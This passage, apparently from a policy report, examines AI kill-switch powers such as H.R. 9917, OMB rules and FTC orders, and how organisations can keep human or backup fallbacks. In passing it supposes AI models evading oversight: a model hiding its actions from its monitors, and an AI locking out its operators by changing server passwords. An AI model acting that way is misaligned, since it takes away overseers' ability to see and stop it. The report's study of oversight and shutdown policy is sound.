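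The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to identify suspected shoplifters, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused customers whom the software had wrongly matched. In a December 2023 case, the FTC banned the company from using the technology for security purposes for five years and ordered it to delete the images and the models derived from them.

Deletion goes further than suspension because the company cannot quietly restore the model once people stop paying attention, but it also destroys evidence. H.R. 9917 instead requires companies to preserve the weights, which makes sense if investigators need to find out why a system went wrong.

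These cases are weak evidence of whether the FTC could remove a system that millions of people depend on. The companies agreed to the orders in settlements, so courts have hardly tested the FTC's power to impose them. Rite Aid had stopped using face recognition in 2020, more than three years before its order. The FTC can also withdraw an order when policy changes. In 2024 it barred the company Rytr from offering an AI tool for writing customer reviews, and in December 2025 it cancelled the order, citing the Trump administration's plan to reduce the burden on AI.

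### When an agency must stop its own system

A rule from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) fits the benefits office almost exactly. Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, applies to "high-impact" AI at federal agencies, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for each such use, including testing before deployment, monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply.

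The memorandum also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement for a particular system, for example because meeting it would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. An agency that has laid off its caseworkers can truthfully say that stopping its software would obstruct critical operations. The waiver is therefore easiest to justify where the agency depends most on the software. Agencies must report waivers to OMB and publish a summary, so outsiders can at least notice if waivers become routine.

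Experience with the Biden administration's version of the rule suggests that agencies would rather get more time than shut a system down. That memorandum had a deadline of December 2024, and OMB granted many extensions. Some of these probably went to useful systems with unfinished paperwork, for which an extension was better than a shutdown. But an agency has reason to be lenient when it decides whether its own system complies and would face a backlog if the system were shut down.

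### Who should decide, and on what evidence?

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier write in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified (Klaassen and Frazier (2026), *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*). H.R. 9917 gives the decision to the secretary. It only partly specifies what would be shut off and when, because it doesn't define "shut down" and its loss-of-control trigger could cover trivial events.

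Supporters argue that a clear power is better than an improvised one. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument, made after the June order, that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. Under the bill, companies would at least know in advance which official can act, whom that official must consult first, and how to appeal. Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to have a guaranteed shutdown capability. The question apparently concerned what companies must be able to do, so the result is weaker support for letting a cabinet secretary order a shutdown.

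The campaign group ControlAI argues in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that governments should be able to stop several companies' systems at once, because a developer that spots a danger in a rival's model might need hours or days to reach the right person. H.R. 9917 would not give the secretary this power. Its orders go to the company responsible for an incident, so the secretary would need to find an incident at each company.

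Critics see more danger in the switch itself. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes the idea as inspired by science fiction in which an AI attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers. A legal order would not stop a system that had locked out its operators. Attackers would also have reason to seize any mechanism that can stop a widely used model, because they could use it to disable hospitals and banks without breaking into their networks. But large developers can already cut off their customers, so the added risk depends on how many more people could trigger a shutdown. The bill leaves the mechanism with the company and gives the government only the power to order its use.

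Political abuse is a more realistic worry. The president can dismiss at will both the secretary and the two officials whom the bill requires the secretary to consult. The courts have already disagreed about whether the government punished Anthropic for criticising it. A president who disliked an AI company could easily find an example of its model pursuing an unintended goal. The bill sets no standard of proof and does not require anyone outside the administration to examine the technical evidence first. It also exempts from freedom of information laws any non-public information that companies submit. There are good reasons to keep a model's weaknesses secret, but the public might then be unable to tell a real emergency from a pretext, as happened with the unexplained letter in June.

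Requiring a hearing before every order would be too slow if a model were attacking a power grid. In coal mining, a 1977 US statute already lets federal inspectors close a surface mine at once if it creates an imminent danger to the public. An operator who asks for temporary relief must get an answer within five days, much as under the AI bill, H.R. 9917. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for mines in 1981. Unlike the AI bill, the mining law also makes a closure order expire after 30 days unless officials have held a public hearing. A similar limit in H.R. 9917 would still let the secretary act within minutes, but the government would have to produce its evidence, perhaps in a closed session, to keep the model off for longer.

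Customers would have even less protection than developers. The bill requires the developer to tell them about an order where practicable, but only the developer can ask for reconsideration or seek review in the D.C. Circuit under the bill. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that such orders raise concerns about business continuity. A developer may have good reasons to settle quickly with the government, and a hospital that relies on its model would have no say in the settlement.

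### Can a system become too widely used to shut down?

Even a well-drafted power is useless if everyone knows that officials won't use it. Governments have had this problem with banks that are too big to fail. A regulator may threaten to close any bank that takes reckless risks, but the managers and creditors of a large one can expect a rescue and so take more risk. In March 2023 Switzerland had a plan ready for winding up Credit Suisse, but the authorities arranged for its rival UBS to take it over with public support, because they feared that using the plan would set off a wider crisis.

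The same reasoning could apply to AI. Suppose a fault in a popular model does $200 million of harm a month, and switching the model off for a month would cost its customers $900 million. A secretary who weighs the two will leave it running. The developer knows this, so it has little reason to fear a shutdown order until the monthly harm approaches $900 million. Each new customer who depends on the model raises that figure, which would give developers another reason to encourage dependence.

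The government stopped Fable 5 within hours but gave the Pentagon six months to remove Claude. The difference in timing is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it, because officials said the Fable 5 order was urgent, while the Claude order followed a contract dispute.

A threat to shut down a single AI model is more believable than a threat to close a bank, because many of the developer's customers could move to a competitor the same day, whereas depositors can't use money frozen in a failed bank.

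Graduated orders reduce the problem further. If most of the $200 million of harm came from the model's ability to run commands on other computers, the secretary could order the developer to disable that feature. If this prevented $150 million of harm a month and cost customers $50 million, the order would be worth making, and the developer would know it. Aviation regulators issue limited orders of this kind. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the next day the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 aircraft of that type with the same panel. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights but kept flying the rest of their fleets.

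A narrow order works only when officials know which part is dangerous, as they did with the aircraft. If a model had begun hiding its actions from its monitors, nobody might know which feature to disable, and the harm could be spread across everything it did. Mild options can also become an excuse for delay. To prevent such delay after an earlier wave of bank failures, Congress passed a law in 1991 that requires US regulators to take increasingly severe action as a bank's capital falls. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2011 that the law had not prevented widespread losses in the financial crisis, partly because capital tends to fall only after a bank is already in trouble. H.R. 9917 has no compulsory steps of this kind and says only that the secretary "may" issue an order.

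Transferring dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version would do more for credibility than any other measure on the bill's list, because it directly lowers the cost of stopping. In the example, if customers' backups cut the cost of a month's shutdown from $900 million to $150 million, even a complete shutdown would be worth ordering. But the secretary's orders go to the developer, which cannot create a backup for a hospital that never prepared one.

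## How can an organisation keep a workable alternative to its AI system?

An official can order a developer to stop a model, but the hospitals and offices that use it have to prepare their own fallbacks. The fallback an organisation needs depends on what might stop its system.

### Four fallbacks and what they cover

| Fallback | One supplier fails | Several suppliers fail together | AI use itself must stop |
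|---|---|---|---|
| A second AI supplier | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| An older or simpler model | Covered if the organisation runs it itself | Covered if the organisation runs it itself | Not covered |
| A reduced human service | Urgent cases only | Urgent cases only | Urgent cases only |
| Full human capacity | Covered | Covered | Covered |

A second supplier is usually the cheapest of these. TechRepublic suggests that businesses worried about shutdown orders keep a redundant system that can switch to another model immediately. Setting up and testing another developer's model in advance would protect the benefits office if its usual supplier went bankrupt or raised its prices.

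Services from two suppliers may still fail at the same time, as ChatGPT and Claude did in September 2026, and the cause may have nothing to do with AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world, and *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found service failures at 759 US hospitals.

An older version of the same model helps if an update goes wrong, but not if the supplier's whole service is down. An open-weight model on the office's own computers would keep working in both cases, though it might be less accurate. Neither option helps if a court rules that software may not refuse disability claims, because the ruling would apply to every model.

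The office needs people who can decide claims without the software. Suppose one claim in ten is urgent because the claimant is dying or about to be evicted. That makes 60 urgent claims a day, which six caseworkers could decide. The office already has 12 caseworkers handling appeals, so it could run an urgent service without hiring anyone if it accepted slower appeals. It would also need a way to find the urgent claims without the software, such as a box to tick on the form.

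Full human capacity means employing another 48 caseworkers. If each costs £50,000 a year, the bill is £2.4 million.

### How much is a reserve worth?

A simple test compares the cost of a reserve with the losses it would prevent. Its value per year is

p × L × (D0 – D1)

where p is the yearly chance of a shutdown, L is the loss per day, and D0 and D1 are the days needed to recover without and with the reserve.

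Suppose a company has a 5% chance of a shutdown each year and would lose £1 million a day until it recovered. Recovery would take 120 days if it had to recruit and train people, but 10 days if it kept trained people in reserve. The reserve is worth 5% × £1 million × (120 – 10) = £5.5 million a year. If the company cares only about average losses, that is the most it should pay.

| Yearly chance of a shutdown (p) | Most the reserve is worth per year |
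|---|---|
| 0.5% | £550,000 |
| 1% | £1.1 million |
| 5% | £5.5 million |
| 10% | £11 million |
| 20% | £22 million |

Nobody has good data on p, the yearly probability of a long shutdown, because long shutdowns of established AI systems have been rare. It's often easier to work out how high p would have to be for a reserve to pay for itself. If this company's reserve cost £2.4 million a year, p would have to be above about 2.2%, or one shutdown every 46 years. Managers who can't say whether p is 4% or 8% can still buy the reserve with some confidence, because both figures are above that threshold.

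Only shutdowns that the reserve covers should count towards p. Suppose the 5% consists of a 4% chance that one supplier fails and a 1% chance that the company has to stop using AI altogether. A second supplier that cuts recovery to 10 days is worth £4.4 million a year. With that supplier in place, a human reserve protects the company only against the remaining 1%, so the reserve's value falls from £5.5 million to £1.1 million. The company could therefore reasonably pay for the second supplier and stop maintaining its human reserve, but having to stop using AI altogether would then cost it £120 million. If that loss would bankrupt the company, it may want to pay more for the reserve than the average loss justifies, as people do when they insure a house.

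The formula also assumes that L stays the same every day. At the benefits office it would grow, because 480 more people would join the queue each working day. After 10 days 4,800 people would be waiting, and after 120 days 57,600. The longer stoppage lasts 12 times as long but causes well over 100 times as much total waiting time. For services with a queue, a quick recovery is therefore worth more than the formula implies.

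A reserve that takes 10 days to start is useless in a three-hour outage, however, because the software will be back first.

### How do hospitals manage on paper?

Hospitals have more experience than most organisations of carrying on after losing their computer systems. Those systems mainly handled records and test results, with little or no AI, but staff faced the same problem of doing by hand what software normally did.

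In November 2017, three emergency departments in one Swedish county lost their electronic records for 96 hours in total, about half of it planned. All three wrote notes on paper but tracked patients in different ways (Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms, 2019, *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*).

| Hospital | How staff tracked patients | Extra staff | Median stay, normally and during the failure |
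|---|---|---|---|
| Linköping | A simple list on the local network | A full team | 3 h 56 min, then 4 h 15 min |
| Norrköping | No prepared method | One doctor by day | 3 h 34 min, then 4 h 50 min |
| Motala | A whiteboard | One doctor by day | 2 h 47 min, then 2 h 50 min |

Norrköping went from 0.71 patients per bed to 1.59. Motala kept its patients moving, but its staff worked harder, and the share of ratings that described the workload as high rose from 23% to 41%. Wretborn and colleagues can't prove that the whiteboard made the difference, since Motala is also the smallest department and staff can see most of it at a glance. Still, a whiteboard is cheap enough to be worth having on this evidence. A lack of server capacity caused the failure. Clinical staff had suggested a full-scale test before the update, but it was turned down, mainly for lack of resources.

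Volume is a bigger problem when the work needs specialists. In 2016 a large English hospital lost its electronic pathology system for three weeks. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 of its staff for *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*. The laboratory normally processed about 2,000 samples a day and had relied on computers for 30 years. It couldn't keep up on paper, and extra people with the right training were hard to find. The hospital had no agreed crisis plan, so managers decided during the outage which wards had priority. They also told doctors to request only urgent tests, and cancelled operations that might need a blood transfusion unless they were life-saving.

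Senior doctors were mostly relaxed about this. Many had trained before routine blood tests were so common, and one surgeon welcomed a return to "clinical intuition and common sense". Junior doctors found it much harder and thought some patients had received treatment they didn't need. The hospital's own review found no harm to patients, though a consultant pathologist described one patient who was treated unnecessarily because the usual computer checks were missing. The seniors' confidence is some evidence that old skills survive, but it also suggests a hospital could lose this fallback when they retire.

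Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment, have been far more dangerous. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked attacks on US hospitals to records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. The attacked hospitals treated 17% to 24% fewer patients in the first week, and patient numbers recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose by 34% to 38%. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, cites an estimate by Neprash's group of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021.

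An attack can take away records, scans, telephones and drug cabinets at once, so these figures overstate the danger of losing one AI tool. They are closer to what might happen if a hospital let AI agents run many of its processes and then lost them all. Straw and colleagues also report that patients crowd nearby hospitals during an attack, so an organisation that plans to send its work elsewhere should check that there will be room.

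Even a good backup plan can be hard to start when staff don't know what has failed. *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes an intensive care unit at King's College Hospital in London that had prepared an online chart in case its main server failed and printed records in case the network failed. During an eight-hour failure, the network worked only in places, so staff took longer to find out what had broken. The plan still let them move to paper and keep the service going.

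### Exit plans in banking

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and insurers to plan for losing a technology supplier. A hosted AI model would normally count as a technology service under the Act. For any service that supports a "critical or important" function, a firm must document an exit plan, test it and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and show how it would move the work and its data to another supplier or back in-house without disrupting its business or making customers' service worse.

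DORA also makes firms keep a register of their technology contracts, which would help a bank find every process that depends on a particular model. Before signing a contract, firms must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether they already depend on other suppliers closely connected to it. Contracts for important functions must include a transition period, during which the old supplier keeps providing its service while the customer moves to a replacement.

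A transition period helps only if the supplier can still operate. It would not have helped a bank that relied on Fable 5 in June, when Anthropic had to stop the model the same evening. A bank can also take work "in-house" by running different software, so it could satisfy DORA without employing anyone who can assess a loan by hand.

### What Knight Capital lacked

In trading, the urgent problem is stopping the software. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders into the US stock market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It eventually lost over $460 million.

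The SEC (2013), the US markets regulator, traced the loss to an old function that Knight no longer used but had left in its order-routing software. A change to the code in 2005 had broken it, so that it no longer detected when an order was complete. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, and on 1 August certain orders set off the broken function, which kept sending more orders. Before the market opened that day, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error. Nobody acted on them, partly because Knight had never designed them as alerts.

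Knight also lacked adequate written procedures for a serious incident. Staff rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the old function there too. An older version is a safe fallback only if someone has checked it recently. Knight paid a $12 million penalty. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, from the law firm WilmerHale, advises that trading firms need controls that halt a system when it misbehaves.

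European rules now require such controls. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which Britain kept after leaving the EU, a firm that trades by algorithm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must know which algorithm or trader sent each order, and its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all the orders, though the firm doesn't need one physical button.

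The same rules require firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorder in the market, have another way to manage the orders and investments it leaves behind, train staff in the plan and test it every year. The benefits office could copy much of this by naming the person who may stop the software, setting out what happens to half-processed claims, and rehearsing the plan once a year. But it can't stop for the day as easily as a trading firm can, because investors can use the firm's competitors, while claimants have no other benefits office to go to.

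### Does any law require people to be available?

The best-known general guidance on managing AI risks in the United States is voluntary. *AI RMF Core* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organisations have procedures for phasing out AI systems safely and give named people responsibility for bypassing or deactivating a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, from the privacy group EPIC, summarises NIST's advice to apply protocols, resources and metrics to the decision to deactivate a system. For example, an office could agree in advance to suspend its software if more than 5% of sampled refusals were wrong, which would make it harder to put off the decision until another audit.

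In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST also tells organisations to consider "viable non-AI alternative systems" when they plan their resources. It doesn't say how much non-AI capacity to keep or how often to test it. NIST is revising the framework.

Some laws give individuals a right to human review. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It allows such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. The EU's top court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so having a person sign off may not exempt a decision from the rule.

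Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows automated decisions more widely but keeps the right to human intervention, with tighter limits on decisions that use health data, such as those on disability claims. The United States has no such general federal right. From January 2027, California's privacy rules will let people opt out of automated decisions on matters such as jobs and loans, but a business can often avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to someone with the power to change the result.

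Meeting these rights requires far fewer people than a full return to human judgement would. In the earlier example, the software refuses 180 claims a day. If a third of those claimants ask for a review, six caseworkers can handle the requests. The office then obeys the law but still cannot decide 600 claims by hand. However, the rights do oblige it to keep a few people who judge whole cases every day, and they could run the urgent service and train others.

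### Do firms test their plans?

Changing AI suppliers is often harder than firms expect. In *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt*, Flanigan (2026) reports a survey of 542 US executives and decision-makers whose organisations pay for AI. Of these, 89% believed they could switch within four weeks. Two-thirds had tried to migrate, and 58% of those said the attempt had failed or had taken much more effort than they expected. Only 42% had contingency plans for outages or changes in price or contract, and 6% said they could lose their main AI supplier tomorrow without interruption.

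Flanigan writes for Zapier, which sells software for connecting and switching between AI models, so the company benefits if readers worry about being unable to switch. The gap between what respondents expected and what they experienced is still believable because they were reporting their own attempts.

Other surveys cover related problems. Blake (2026), in *Cloud Cutoff Would Paralyze 97% of IT Teams, Study Finds*, reports that only 2.9% of enterprises could move critical cloud work to another provider within 30 days. Moving everything a company runs in a cloud is a much bigger job than changing one AI model, and needing more than 30 days doesn't mean the company would be paralysed. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) describes research by the backup company Keepit, which found that about 90% of organisations had tested a large-scale data recovery at least once, though seldom regularly.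 They tested recovery of login systems far less often than recovery of office software. IT-Online adds that only 41% had significantly changed their recovery plans because of AI.

None of these figures shows whether a firm could give the work back to people, and there is very little public evidence of firms rehearsing this. A rehearsal can be small. The benefits office could have six caseworkers spend one day deciding 60 randomly chosen claims from the original letters, with the software switched off. It would learn how long staff now take to decide a claim, how often they disagree with the software, and which records are missing. The results would also replace some of the guesses in the standby formula.

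### Are human reserves too expensive, too rusty or too inaccurate?

Reserve staff can do other work, since paying 48 people to wait for a failure would be hard to defend. Suppose 36 former caseworkers have moved to other jobs in the office, and each spends one working day in 20 deciding claims. That averages 1.8 people a day and costs about £90,000 a year in staff time, compared with £2.4 million for 48 people waiting. In an emergency, the 36 could join the 12 who handle appeals and decide 480 claims a day between them. The backlog after a month would be 2,400 claims instead of 9,600. Appeals and the 36 people's usual work would have to wait, and the office would need to train a replacement whenever one of them left.

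This also partly answers the objection that staff lose their skills without practice, provided they judge each file before seeing the software's recommendation. One day a month may not be enough, so the office would have to test the staff and adjust how often they practise. It should also lower its estimate of the reserve's value to account for the chance that the reserve won't work. If the company in the earlier example thought its reserve had a 70% chance of working, the reserve would be worth £3.85 million a year instead of £5.5 million.

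The hardest objection to answer is that people may do the work worse without the AI. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, which involved about 106,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists working with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method of two radiologists reading each scan. AI also cut the number of readings by 44%. If a programme that screens 100,000 women a year lost the AI, it might find 140 fewer cancers a year and would need almost 80% more readings. Some of the missed cancers would cause harm, though perhaps not all.

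An organisation can include the cost of additional human mistakes in its estimate. If staff mistakes cost a company £200,000 a day more than the AI's would have, relying on staff for 110 days costs an extra £22 million. This reduces the reserve's value in the earlier example from £5.5 million to £4.4 million a year, so the reserve may still be worth buying.

How much this objection matters depends on why the AI stopped. If a supplier withdrew a good screening tool, the programme should replace it with another as soon as it could and have its radiologists do the tool's work in the meantime. If the tool had started missing tumours in one group of women, its earlier average accuracy would be a poor reason to keep using it for them. The programme could return those women's scans to two radiologists and leave the AI on for everyone else, which would take far fewer people than replacing it completely.
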